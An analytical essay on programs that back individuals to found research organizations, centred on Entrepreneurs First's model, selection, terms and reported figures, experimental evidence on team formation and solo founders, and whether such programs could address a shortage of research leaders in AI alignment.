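# Programs that back people to start research organizations, and whether they would work for AI alignment

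## What it means to back a person before a project

Most public money for research goes to projects. A university scientist writes a plan, other scientists rate it, and the funder pays for the plans with the highest ratings. A few programs instead pick a person, often someone with no company, colleagues or settled idea, and help that person start an organization. Entrepreneurs First, an investment firm launched in 2011, does this with people who want to found technology start-ups. Convergent Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, looks for people to lead teams that build tools for other scientists.

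A *research founder* is a person who starts and leads a new organization whose main product is research or research tools, such as a neuroscientist who leaves her university to set up a 20-person institute for mapping brain wiring. A *talent investor* is a funder that commits to individuals before they have a company, and often before they have an idea or a co-founder. One example is a fund that pays 50 engineers to spend three months looking for partners and asks for a business plan only at the end. The term comes from the industry. In McKinsey's interview *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, from about 2022, Clifford described his firm's method as "talent investing" and contrasted it with venture funds that hear pitches from teams that already have an idea.

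Science has an older version of this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, appoints scientists and gives them long-term money to follow their own interests. Rubin, testifying for the institute before a US House committee, summed up its philosophy as "people, not projects". But the scientists it appoints have already made their names. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a commentary on the model, counts about 250 of them and calls them part of a scientific elite. Giving them more freedom is much less risky than giving an unproven scientist an organization to build.

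### How research money usually reaches a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a good example of the ordinary route. It awarded $35.3 billion in grants in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). Most of its outside grants go to universities and medical schools, which hire scientists to carry out specific projects, as an interviewee explains in Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*. Formally, the institution receives the grant, not the scientist (NIH, 2026).

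Reviewers then judge the plan. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force since January 2025, they give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They mark the researchers' expertise and the institution's resources as sufficient or explain what is missing, without giving a score, and weigh that judgment in an overall rating of the project's likely impact.

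NIH made that change to keep a scientist's general reputation from swaying reviewers. The worry is fair, and it applies even more to programs that back people, because a funder with no plan to read has to rely on credentials, impressions and what other people say. The drawback of the NIH approach is that reviewers have to judge an application almost entirely by its plan. They look at the background to the study, which may include preliminary data, and at sample sizes, methods of analysis and whether the work fits the proposed timeline. Someone who is still looking for colleagues, and still unsure which of several ideas is right, has little to submit.

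Some people cannot apply at all. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposal guide lists "Unaffiliated Individuals" as ineligible. Those who can apply spend about three full working weeks on a proposal that has roughly a one-in-five chance of being funded. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year, makes about 8,300 awards, and estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access* (2026).

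The odds have recently been worse at NIH, where the success rate for research project applications fell from 18.5% in fiscal year 2024 to 13.0% in 2025. NIH attributes part of the fall in awards to paying for more grants in full at the start. *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) shows that the median age at which investigators win a first major NIH grant is about 42 and has barely changed in five years. That median excludes people who gave up before winning one.

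In 2025, 18.9% of early-stage investigators who applied for major NIH grants won one, almost the same as the 19.6% of established investigators. NIH gives early-stage applications priority. The lowest success rate, 10.0%, was among people new to NIH who had finished their training more than ten years earlier. An engineer who comes to biology after 12 years in industry would fall into that group. These are raw rates, and weaker applications may explain some of the gap, since reviewers discussed an application from 52% of these newcomers, compared with 69% of established investigators.

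The kind of work can be as much of an obstacle as the applicant's history. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), by Convergent Research's founders, Marblestone and Gamick, argues that universities generally do not provide the engineering teams that large datasets and research tools require, while venture capital has little reason to fund tools that everybody can use. A person whose idea needs two dozen engineers for five years and produces something free fits neither. Their organization exists to fill this gap, so Marblestone and Gamick are hardly neutral about its size, but their account of the incentives is plausible.

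People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, look at these programs because they report a shortage of people who can set a research direction and lead a team. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that too few senior researchers can supervise others, so organizations hire only people who need little supervision and can typically set their own agenda. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers likewise said they want people who can take responsibility for a piece of work and lead it. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says founders are also scarce, but it draws mainly on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director, so it is not fully independent of MATS's account.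 The head of the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, who posts as lukeprog (2025), wrote that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. A shortage of senior researchers is not quite the same as a shortage of founders, though, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published on hiring, found no solid evidence that there are too few founders.

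### Four questions for any program

Programs that say they back people can differ widely in who supplies the idea, how they choose the leader, what support they give, and what decides whether the venture continues.

Clifford says that "the talent comes up with the ideas", and that his firm has gone wrong whenever it tried to be clever about predicting the future. A *venture studio* instead develops ideas itself and then recruits people to lead the companies built on them. lukeprog describes an approach in between, in which staff at Coefficient Giving sketch a project that would fill a gap, look for a suitable founder, and then reshape the project around that founder's strengths. Who comes up with the idea affects what kind of person a program needs. Someone who is very good at running another person's plan may not be good at finding a plan worth running, and the reverse is at least as common.

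A program that chooses a leader before there is a plan needs other evidence. It can review candidates' track records, interview them, ask their former colleagues, or watch them work for several weeks before it commits. Entrepreneurs First looks for "edge", its term for something in a person's background that could support a plausible story about a big company six months later. Making the final choice later gives the program more evidence but takes more time from the candidates it rejects.

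Support starts with money, usually a salary or an investment. It may also include laboratory space, training, introductions and *co-founder matching*, in which a program brings strangers together so that they can try working with each other and start an organization. If Convergent Research's experience is typical, scientists also need help with specific parts of running an organization that graduate school rarely teaches. Marblestone and Gamick report that some of their founders struggle to make high-stakes decisions quickly, release results that do not yet feel perfect, and manage a growing, changing staff. They now recommend that leaders have executive coaches and hire experienced operational and technical managers early.

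For ordinary start-ups, the *market test* largely determines which failing ventures stop: paying customers and later investors either give them money or withhold it. A company that sells laboratory software fails the test if no laboratory will buy its product after a year of sales calls. Clifford says that most of his firm's failed ventures end early for this sort of reason, and only a few because the founders ran the company badly. The investors' half of the test is *follow-on funding*, the money a venture raises from others after a program first backs it. If a program puts $100,000 into a company and, a year later, a venture fund adds $2 million, the $2 million is follow-on funding.

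Neither half transfers easily to research. Start-ups usually measure progress by raising the next round, adding users and growing revenue, but Marblestone and Gamick found that these measures "do not easily map" to building basic research capabilities. They advise their teams to set *go/no-go points*, which are dates agreed in advance when a project continues or stops depending on whether it has reached an agreed result. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which result would be good enough and whether the team has reached it. Customers in a market decide this with their own money, whereas a nonprofit relies on its funder or board, who may know less about the work than the people whose jobs depend on the decision.

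### What a portfolio's total value leaves out

Programs of this kind often report the total value of their companies, or how much money those companies have raised. We can conclude little from such a total. For example, a hypothetical program backs 100 people, and each starts one company. Ten years later, 70 of the companies have closed, 29 are worth $2 million each, and one is worth $942 million. The portfolio is worth $1 billion, and one company accounts for 94% of it.

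Luck explains a lot of that number. Suppose each person the program backs has a one-in-a-hundred chance of building a company that large. Then a group of 100 has about a 37% chance of producing no such company, a 37% chance of producing exactly one, and a 26% chance of producing two or more. So the same program, with equally good people and equally good support, would end up with something like $60 million instead of $1 billion more than a third of the time. Real venture capital returns are lopsided too. Clifford says the winners are so big that they pay for everything else many times over.

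Suppose the program also turned away another 100 applicants who were just as able, and nobody kept track of them. They might have built a $942 million company of their own, or nothing much. Without that record, we can't tell from the billion dollars whether the program transformed its founders' prospects or made no difference to them.

A *selection effect* is a good result that comes from choosing strong people rather than from anything the program did for them. A running club that admits only people who have already finished a marathon in under three hours will win races without any coaching. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people and ideas without the program. If an engineer has already agreed to start a company with a friend next month, the company exists in the counterfactual too.

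Comparing the people a program took with the people it rejected does not remove the problem. In the example, the 100 companies are worth $10 million each on average. Suppose rejected applicants went on to build companies worth $3 million on average. The $7 million difference combines the effect of the program's help with its skill in choosing people. If the chosen people would have averaged $8 million on their own, the help added $2 million per company and the choosing accounts for the other $5 million. An evaluator can observe the $10 million and $3 million averages but not the $8 million one, and so cannot tell how much of the difference came from the program's help.

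How much this matters depends on who is paying. An investor who owns shares in the big company can make money by choosing well, whether or not the program helped. A charitable funder needs to care whether it helped, because paying people for what they would have done anyway adds nothing. Choosing well can still be a contribution if the funder finds an able person whom nobody else would have funded, since even a plain salary may then change what that person does. The counterfactual also has to include the job the founder gave up, because a good laboratory loses something when a senior researcher leaves to start an organization.

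Clifford says Entrepreneurs First's mission is to make "companies happen that otherwise wouldn't exist". In the same interview he mentions that its companies had raised over a billion dollars, but that is little evidence that they wouldn't have existed without the program. Researchers who study science funding have faced the same difficulty. Howard Hughes investigators were outstanding before the institute appointed them, so counting their later successes would not isolate the effect of the funding. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) used differences between funding streams in the life sciences to try to estimate the effect of the incentives themselves.

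The cleanest remedy would be a lottery that takes 200 applicants who all meet the program's standard, admits 100 at random, and follows everybody. Even a lottery would fail to reliably detect an effect on rare outcomes, such as building a giant organization. Suppose a program doubled a founder's chance of building one, from 1% to 2%. By a standard sample-size calculation, an evaluator would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 23 years for a program that admits 100 people a year. So an evaluator has to look at more common outcomes, such as whether the person started an organization, whether it still exists after three years, or whether other researchers use what it made. These are weaker measures of what people ultimately want, but a group of 100 is enough to learn something about them.

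Follow-on funding has two advantages as a measure: it arrives within a year or two, and outsiders are risking their own money. But later investors may be relying on the first backer's name, so the sum may partly measure the program's reputation. Funding also depends on interest rates. Clifford said that near-zero rates had driven a nontrivial part of the venture boom, and he expected some of the valuations of 2021 to come down. Finally, money raised is a cost of doing the work, so a team that solves its problem with $3 million looks worse on this measure than a team that raises $30 million and solves nothing.

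Follow-on funding is less informative about a nonprofit when its funders are not independent of one another. In AI safety, they may not be very independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money, so an organization's first and second grants could easily come from the same few people.

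## Entrepreneurs First: investing before there is an idea or a team

Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck left the consultancy McKinsey in 2011 with ideas for a dating app that would introduce people to friends of their friends, and for Entrepreneur First, which they later renamed Entrepreneurs First. Bentinck recalled in Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First CEO Alice Bentinck* (2025) that they didn't really expect Entrepreneur First to work, but it soon took up so much of their time that they dropped the app. Bentinck became chief executive in late 2023, when Clifford stepped down to work with the UK government. He still chairs the firm.

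They started it because they thought the world was missing out on some of its best founders. When Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and one of the firm's investors, interviewed them in 2022 about their book *How to Be a Founder*, Clifford gave two reasons. In much of the world, ambitious people become bankers or civil servants because that is the obvious career where they live. And people who do want to start a company often don't know anyone suitable to start it with, which is much less of a problem in Silicon Valley because so many people there are thinking about start-ups.

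Clifford's argument depends on place. Someone in Silicon Valley who has never thought of starting a company, he said, is probably not going to be a great founder, because everyone around them is thinking about it. In London or Bangalore, never having considered it is very weak evidence about a person's ability. The argument is persuasive for London in 2011, but it fits less well with how the firm recruits now. Its press release, Venture Capital Access Online's *Entrepreneurs First Raises $200m of Fresh Capital* (2026), mentions full-time scouts at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. Perhaps the scouts reach students so early that few have had time to start anything.

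### Six months in the program

People apply to Entrepreneurs First as individuals and don't need a co-founder. According to the program's answers to common questions, they don't need an idea for a company either, and friends who want to join together must apply separately. EnSpire Oxford's *Entrepreneur First*, a notice for the 2025 London program, appealed to readers "impatient to see your PhD research get applied".

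The screening has changed over time. In 2014, the half of candidates who passed the first cut had ten minutes on Skype to explain the thinking behind things they had built. Those who passed that stage met Bentinck, Clifford and current participants in person and took a technical test, according to Fortune's *A tech accelerator grows in London* (2014). By 2022 the firm was getting around 20,000 applications a year. It ran two groups of about 50 people a year in each of six cities, so it had roughly 600 places and took about 3% of applicants. More recently it has also used a 48-hour hackathon to bring candidates together, as TBPN Digest's *Entrepreneur First's Alice Bentinck on finding pre-idea founders and running demo day* (2025) describes. Two days of building together probably reveal more about candidates than a short call, though they favor people who do their best work quickly.

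If the firm accepts the physicist, she goes to a residential weekend with the rest of her group and then spends 12 weeks in the London office. The firm calls this stage Form. According to Entrepreneurs First's *How we add value*, the firm encourages people to pair up, split and pair up again for the first eight weeks. She might spend a week with a software engineer, asking hospital managers whether they would buy a cheaper scanner, and then try a different partner and a different problem. Each week she also meets a *Talent Investor*, a staff member who picks participants and then advises them.

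Clifford told Hoffman that working together is the only real way to test a co-founder. Friends often avoid finding out whether they work well together, because a break-up would be awkward. Strangers in a program full of other possible partners can find out in days. Bentinck added that new pairs need to talk openly about their roles, how to split the shares and how to give each other feedback. According to The MBS Group's *Tech Q&A*, the firm once had full-time staff to break up pairs that were not working well together.

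The firm says 80% of participants find a co-founder within eight weeks. At the end of the 12 weeks, teams pitch to the firm's investment committee, and those that pass move to San Francisco for a second 12-week stage, called Launch. There the firm helps with visas and housing and runs workshops on selling and raising money. The stage ends with a *demo day*, where founders present their companies to investors. In *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026), Bentinck says many companies now raise $2 million to $3 million within three or four days of finishing.

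By then a team usually has some sign that customers want what it is making. Entrepreneurs First's April 2025 demo-day page listed a $70,000 contract for Autoset, which generates data for AI systems, and $3.8 million in letters of intent for Bubble Robotics, which makes robots for work at sea. Customers sign letters of intent to state that they expect to buy, but the letters usually aren't binding, so the contract is much better evidence. TBPN Digest reports that half of the 20 AI companies the firm presented in October 2025 had passed $100,000 in revenue less than three months after incorporating. The market test therefore starts within about six months of the founders first meeting.

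### What the firm pays and what it gets

In London the physicist receives a £6,000 grant when she accepts her place, according to the terms Entrepreneurs First listed in July 2026. If she never forms a company, or the committee rejects her team, she owes nothing and Entrepreneurs First takes no shares.

If the team passes, the firm invests $125,000 for 8% of the company, which values it at about $1.56 million. It invests through a *SAFE*, a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. The team can also take a second $125,000 from the firm and a partner, Transpose Platform, if it moves to San Francisco and incorporates in Delaware. This second investment is also a SAFE, but it takes on the best terms the company later gives any other SAFE investor instead of setting its own price.

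Suppose the company then raises $2 million from other investors on SAFEs that value it at $10 million, including the new money. Those investors will get 20%. The firm's second $125,000 converts on the same terms and buys 1.25%, while its first still buys 8%. The founders keep about 71%, or 35% each if there are two of them. The firm's first $125,000 therefore buys more than six times as much of the company as the second does a few months later.

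Bentinck (2024), in *Updating our global pre-seed investment offer to up to $250k*, announced the same basic deal for companies formed that year, with the second half open only to founders who came to San Francisco. The 2026 press release goes further, saying that all of the firm's companies now incorporate in the United States and that the firm expects them to build from San Francisco. The London terms still provide for companies that incorporate in Britain, France or India, so there may be exceptions. The firm can also invest more in its companies later, up to $5 million according to Laoun (2026), in *Entrepreneurs First raises $200M to support early-stage founders*. That would be useful, but more money from the original backer doesn't show that an outside investor thinks the company is worth funding.

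In September 2026, Entrepreneurs First offered founders in the United States up to $250,000 on the first day, possibly before they had a partner or a settled idea. People who were less sure could instead take a $10,000 grant and three months of housing without giving up any shares. The first option is a purer form of talent investing than the London program. But the firm commits its money without first watching a person work for 12 weeks, so it has to judge people correctly much more often in the early interviews.

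### Why an idea should start from a founder's "edge"

In about 2014 the firm noticed that many of its participants wanted to fix online dating. They included machine-learning engineers, very senior lawyers and a recent graduate who had interned at a construction company, Bentinck told Hoffman. They were ignoring everything they knew to work on a fashionable problem that they understood no better than anyone else. The firm responded with the idea of "edge", which is that a founder should start from a skill or knowledge that most people lack and look for problems where it helps. It now uses edge both to choose people and to guide their ideas.

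Entrepreneur First's recruiting slides from 2019 list three types of edge. A *tech edge* is a deep understanding of a technology, such as machine learning. A *domain edge* comes from working in an industry and seeing a problem there that technology might solve. The third is "catalyst", which the slides don't define.

An edge can be fairly modest. The founder of Cleo, an app that helps young people manage their money, had spent about a year or 18 months at a fast-growing financial technology company in London. That did not make him an authority on finance, but he had seen how such companies worked and was young enough to understand customers his own age. Cleo grew out of that combination. Entrepreneur's *How This British 'Talent Investor' is Helping Startups in Asia* gives a more technical example. Rohit Jha studied electrical engineering in Singapore and traded currencies at a bank before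 joining Entrepreneurs First's first Singapore group. His company, Transcelestial, uses lasers to provide fast data connections.

The founder uses her edge to develop a *belief* about the world, which should hold for the life of the company, and a *hunch* about what to build, which should change easily. Bentinck's example is her own firm, which still believes that the world is missing out on good founders but changes its hunch about what to do roughly every two years. Two people can also combine their edges. If our physicist knows how to make a sensitive magnetic detector and her partner has run a railway's maintenance budget, they might look for cracks in rails, an idea neither would be likely to have alone.

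This is why Bentinck wants people to look for a partner and an idea at the same time. She says people usually have an idea first and then find somebody to help build it. According to the MBS Group, however, participants discussed ideas only once the right teams were in place. Entrepreneurs First may have changed its approach, or that description may have been simplified.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly the experience of the firm's founders. They have seen a great many pitches, and Bentinck says the ideas are so similar that a team's ability to carry one out matters more. A good test would compare teams that built on their edge with teams of similar ability that chased a fashionable idea, but the firm has offered no such comparison. An edge can also be identified in hindsight, because almost any successful founder's past includes something that looks relevant once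 the company is doing well.

### Whom the firm picks, and what it says it got wrong

According to the 2019 slides, the firm wants people who are smart and committed, and have an edge and some insight. The slides also list mindsets that help a founder succeed, including competitiveness, long-term thinking and "honey badger"-ness, and describe mindsets as learnable. Clifford has likewise said entrepreneurship is "largely culturally determined", and that good founders have much in common with good executives. He told McKinsey that the difference he looks for is whether a person can make things happen with almost no resources and no clear instructions.

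In its current answers to applicants, the firm puts more weight on the traits people arrive with. It looks for "outliers", people early in their careers who have done much better than their peers, and wants them to have two "intrinsics", ambition and what it calls founder aptitude. Signs of aptitude include a strong habit of acting quickly and a history of other people following one's decisions. Most participants have a technical background. The emphasis on existing traits contrasts with the view that "mindsets are learnable", although a firm could reasonably believe that people can learn to be founders and still prefer those who need less teaching.

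These criteria would probably miss some good research leaders. A scientist who spends four years on one instrument may have no record of quick action, and a 45-year-old laboratory manager is not early in her career. This isn't a problem for the firm, which is looking for people who can build a very large company.

Its founders are fairly open about their mistakes, the largest of which seems to have been international expansion. Between 2016 and 2020 the firm opened in Singapore, Berlin, Hong Kong, Paris, Bangalore and Toronto, and it has since closed all of these programs except Paris and Bangalore. Bentinck told Sifted that the attempt was "pretty painful" and that returns in London were far better. The firm ran much the same program in each city, so if success depended mainly on the matching process, returns would probably have been more similar. London had a head start, more investors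 nearby and more alumni, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does suggest that a program of this kind depends heavily on its surroundings.

Bentinck also says they underestimated how much American customers would help. She says American customers sign contracts within weeks, while European customers take months. According to the 2026 press release, companies now take half as long to raise money as they did before the move to San Francisco, and their valuations have doubled. The move coincided with a boom in AI investment, which would have raised valuations for many of these companies wherever they were. American investors may also pay more for the same company.

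### The figures since 2019

For years, the firm has published a running total of its companies' value. Bdaily's *London's Entrepreneur First secures $115m for new global deep-tech fund* (2019) gives an early total, and AI Ecosystem's *Entrepreneur First Investor* repeats the firm's self-description from about 2021. The encyclopedia entry *Alice Bentinck* gives a lower value for 2025 than Sifted reported that July.

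| Date | People | Companies | Stated value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | over 1,200 | over 200 | $1.5 billion | Bdaily |
| 2019 | over 1,500 | over 250 | £1.6 billion | Entrepreneur First slides |
| About 2021 | over 5,000 | over 300 | over $5 billion | AI Ecosystem |
| 2022 | not given | about 500 | about $10 billion | Hoffman |
| 2025 | not given | not given | over $11 billion | *Alice Bentinck* |
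| July 2025 | not given | nearly 500 | $13 billion | Sifted |
| March 2026 | not given | not given | over $16 billion | Venture Capital Access Online |

These figures are not very consistent. The 2026 press release gives a total of $3 billion for 2021, which is less than the firm was claiming at about that time and far below the $10 billion its founders gave the next year. Growth to $16 billion is more than fivefold from $3 billion, but 60% from $10 billion. Clifford also said in 2022 that the firm was producing about 120 companies a year, yet the total number of companies was still "nearly 500" three years later. Closing four sites would explain some of that, and the firm may have changed what it counts.

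We can estimate from the 2019 slides how many participants ended up with a company. If each of the 250 companies had two founders from the program, then 500 of the 1,500 alumni started one, or a third. The February 2019 figures also give a third. With three founders per company, the share would be half. Assuming two founders per company, the firm's plan at the time, for 300 companies from 2,200 people over three years, implies 27%, and its 2022 figures of about 600 places and 120 companies a year imply 40%. So it seems likely that between 60% and 75% of participants left without a company from the program.

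This is compatible with 80% finding a co-founder, but it means that at least half of those who did ended up without a company. Some pairs presumably split, and the committee turned others down. Bentinck told Hoffman that she and Clifford had probably sat on investment committees for more than 2,000 companies, about four times the number the firm had built by then. She gave that rough figure in conversation, and some teams may have pitched more than once, but it suggests the committee rejects many teams.

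### Value on paper and cash returned

A few companies seem to account for a large part of the total. In about 2021 the firm valued Tractable, which uses AI to analyze images, at $1 billion, up to a fifth of the "over $5 billion" it claimed for more than 300 companies. If the total was $3 billion, as the firm now says, Tractable was a third of it. An older description, Escape the City's *Entrepreneur First*, puts the combined value of 80 companies at over $1 billion. One of them was Magic Pony Technology, a video compression company that Twitter bought for $150 million in 2016.

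Nobody outside the firm can do the same calculation for the $16 billion, because the firm has not published each company's value or how many have closed. Bentinck names Cleo, PolyAI, Gensyn, Aztec and Comind among the current winners. Incubator List's *Entrepreneur First*, a directory entry from April 2026, lists 370 investments and 23 "exits", which usually means sales of the company or stock market listings. It gives no source for these numbers, and an exit can be a sale for very little.

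Most of the $16 billion does not belong to the firm. If it held 8% of every company, its share would be about $1.3 billion before later rounds diluted it, and its outside investors would have a claim on part of that. Little of the firm's share has become cash. Bentinck told Lewin that the firm had not yet begun to actively generate returns or sold down any of its holdings, though it was working on plans to do so. The firm presumably received some money from the sale of Magic Pony and from Spotify's 2022 purchase of Sonantic, a speech company, but it has not said how much.

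Entrepreneurs First raised $200 million in March 2026, but Bentinck told Lewin that $130 million of it would go into the management company, which employs the staff and runs the programs. That leaves at most $70 million for the fund that backs start-ups. The investors valued the management company at $1.3 billion. They include well-informed people, such as the founders of Stripe, and their investment is evidence that they expect the firm to do well. But some of them had backed it before, and they were judging its prospects as an investment, which don't depend on what would have happened without the firm.

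Two of the older companies are better evidence of what would have happened without the program than any of the totals. Magic Pony's founders, Rob Bishop and Zehan Wang, both studied at Imperial College London but did not meet until they joined the program. John Flynn, who co-founded Sonantic, says on Entrepreneurs First's website that the company would not exist without the firm, because he would not have met his co-founder. It is hard to see how either company would have started otherwise. But we can't know whether Bishop, for example, would have started something just as good with somebody else. The firm also chooses which testimonials to show, and naturally picks founders who did well.

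### Objections to the model

Some investors and founders in Europe complain that the firm takes the region's best people and has them set up companies in America. Bentinck responds in Sifted that there is "a lot of nationalism" in venture capital, and that British founders who succeed in America will later expand back into Britain. She also says her job is to make Entrepreneurs First as valuable as possible. This last answer is more convincing, because although founders may well return, the firm would have good reason to move them even if they didn't.

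People told Clifford and Bentinck early on that pairing people quickly was crazy, and the conventional advice in Silicon Valley was never to start a company with a stranger. They reply that strangers find out sooner whether they can work together. This seems right for the first few weeks, but it is less clear by week seven, when most of the group has paired off and the committee is a month away. Bentinck herself warns that founders with few options persuade themselves that the most convenient co-founder is the right one, and a deadline could easily have that effect inside the program. The firm does not publish how many funded pairs split within two years, which would help settle the question.

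Giving up 8% for $125,000 is expensive for anyone who already has a co-founder and could raise money elsewhere, but it may be a bargain for someone who would otherwise have stayed in a job. The firm also has to pay for participants who leave without forming a company. At the 2019 rate of six participants per company, today's £6,000 grants would cost £36,000 for every company formed, before staff and offices. A charity that copied the program would have the same costs but no shares to pay for them.

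The pressure on scientists to make something commercial matters most for anyone who wants research from a program like this. The firm recruits people with doctorates and values technical skill highly, but it directs that skill toward things people will buy. "We're not building charities here," Bentinck told Hoffman, and Clifford said that a hunch isn't real if no one wants it enough to pay. That is good advice for a company, but if our physicist arrived wanting to design a detector that any laboratory could copy for free, she would have 12 weeks to turn it into a product or find a different idea.

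## What experiments show about forming founding teams

Entrepreneurs First and other matching programs assume that people who have just met can become good co-founders, and that a team generally does better than a lone founder. If the first assumption is wrong, the programs should recruit groups of friends. If the second is wrong, they could skip matching and pay promising people to start alone.

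The usual argument for having a co-founder is that starting a company is too much work for one person. In *Solo vs. Co*, Howell and Bingham (2019) write that co-founders help to write code, find customers and pitch to investors, and share the emotional strain. They add that most venture capitalists are reluctant to fund a company with only one founder. But people usually choose their own co-founders, so any apparent benefit could be a selection effect, because the most able founders may attract the best partners. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly deciding who gets to choose their co-founders.

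### An experiment with 310 student teams

*Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on forming teams in a compulsory business course for engineering undergraduates at a German university. The 939 students took the course in 2016 and 2017 and didn't know they were in an experiment. They worked in 310 teams, nearly all of three people, and had 11 weeks to turn an idea into a pitch of at most ten slides for imaginary investors.

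The researchers randomly decided whether students could choose their teammates, their idea, both or neither. Students who couldn't choose their idea got one of 15 one-page descriptions of a problem, with a hint at a solution. Those who could choose teammates went into a hallway, where a bell rang every two minutes to encourage them to talk to somebody new. Teams took an average of 13 minutes to form, and students tended to pick people they already knew.

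Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the pitches without seeing the students' names or pictures. Each pitch went to three judges, who scored it for novelty, feasibility and market potential, estimated its chance of success and how likely they would be to invite the team to a meeting, and divided an imaginary $1 million among the pitches they had read. The researchers averaged these six measures into one score. The table shows how each group's scores differed from those of the students who chose neither, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. A rise of 0.4 standard deviations would take a team from the middle of the class to ahead of about 66% of it.

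| What students chose | Simple difference in score | Difference after adjustment | Difference in the team's own estimate of its chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7 points lower (not significant) |
| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1 point lower (not significant) |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 (not significant) | 14 points higher |

The adjustment accounts for differences between semesters, mentors and judges, and for the order in which judges read the pitches. Boss and colleagues estimate that choosing an idea helped most, raising the average imaginary investment from $14,103 to $31,092. Choosing teammates seems to have helped about half as much, but this result is shaky because the unadjusted difference is close to zero and the adjusted one is only marginally significant under the more cautious of the researchers' two methods.

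Students who chose both their idea and their teammates scored 0.10 above those who chose neither, whereas the separate effects of the two choices add up to 0.60. Among students who chose their own idea, those assigned random teammates did better than those who picked their teammates.

The assigned ideas were probably no worse than the students' own, since online workers rated a sample of each and the ratings did not differ significantly. A better fit between the idea and the team's interests and skills explained about 13% of the benefit of choosing an idea. Most of the benefit remains unexplained, though the researchers suspect that people work harder on an idea they chose.

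The small benefit of having both freedoms is harder to explain. Students who picked their teammates ended up in teams with less variety in gender, subject and time at the university, but this didn't account for the drop. The researchers favor overconfidence as the explanation. Students with both freedoms rated their chance of success 14 percentage points higher than students with neither did, while the judges rated it only about 2 points higher. Working with a friend on their own idea may feel to students like an early success, leading the team to seek less criticism and put in less effort.

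This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The teams were overconfident by the end, but the researchers did not show that this made their work worse. They found no significant difference in attendance, one of their rough measures of effort. Teams with both freedoms were also less likely to lose a member, so they seem to have been content.

Entrepreneurs First differs from the experiment in several ways, although letting people choose both a partner and an idea resembles the combination that worked badly. Its participants choose among strangers, have weeks instead of 13 minutes, and regularly face questions from staff. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a stranger is not obviously a worse partner than a friend, at least for 11 weeks. Even that evidence comes from undergraduates who had no salary or shares at stake. Judges can also reward a persuasive pitch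 immediately, while a research team may need two years to find out whether its instrument works.

### Founding alone

Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, compared solo founders with teams in 3,526 ventures that had raised money on Kickstarter, a website where members of the public help to pay for a project before it is finished. All of the ventures had set up a formal organization. Their founders answered a survey between six months and six years after launching their projects. Converting the researchers' unadjusted estimates into percentages gives roughly the following:

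| Number of founders | Still running as a business | Still running as a nonprofit, artistic or other venture | Closed or suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 36% | 17% |

The pattern held after the researchers accounted for differences in experience, industry, money raised and several other factors. Solo founders also reported more revenue than pairs, and about as much as larger teams.

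Somers's article for MIT's business school, *2 founders are not always better than 1*, makes the stronger claim that solo founders are "twice as likely to succeed". By the figures above, 66% and 46%, they are about 1.4 times as likely to have a running business. Their odds of having one, meaning the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't, are more than twice as high. If we also count the nonprofit and artistic ventures as successes, the comparison is about 90% against 82%.

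Even these smaller differences may have causes other than the number of founders. People who start alone may do so because they already have the skills they need. A one-person business can also keep going on an income too small to support three founders, so it may survive longer without being any better. The data cover only people who had already raised money, leaving out those who tried alone and gave up before that point. Only 16% of the people the researchers contacted completed even part of the survey. Greenberg and Mollick call their work descriptive and accept that solo founders and teams will differ in other ways.

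The nonprofit column combines nonprofits with artistic projects, and a theater company is likely to have several founders from the start, so the column doesn't show that a nonprofit with one founder is more likely to close. About 45% of all the ventures were in the arts, and few of them probably resembled a laboratory that needs a biologist and an optical engineer before it can start work.

The share of new American start-ups with a solo founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025, according to data from the company Carta reported by the start-up blog Mean CEO. But solo-led companies founded in 2024 received only 14.7% of the cash raised in priced share sales. Investors may be prejudiced against them, or people who need a lot of money may look for a co-founder first. TinySeed's *Founding Team Vs. Solo Founder, Which Is Better?* describes a survey of independent software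 companies in which solo founders had started 56% of the 534 that responded. These figures don't show that founding alone is better, but they are a good reason to doubt a rule that nobody may start without a partner.

### Where the "65% of start-ups" claim comes from

*What Do Venture Capitalists Do?*, a 1989 article by Michael Gorman and William Sahlman, surveyed a few dozen investors, who blamed problems with senior management for 65% of the failures among companies they had backed. Noam Wasserman took the number from this article for his book *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012). People who recommend careful co-founder matching often say that 65% of start-ups fail because the founders fall out, and they usually get the number from Wasserman's book.

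Management problems include much more than conflict between founders. A chief executive who can't control spending is one, even if everyone gets along, and that person may not be a founder. The survey also recorded investors' opinions about why companies failed, and investors had some reason to blame weak managers rather than their own decision to fund a bad idea. It covered companies with venture capital, which most start-ups never raise.

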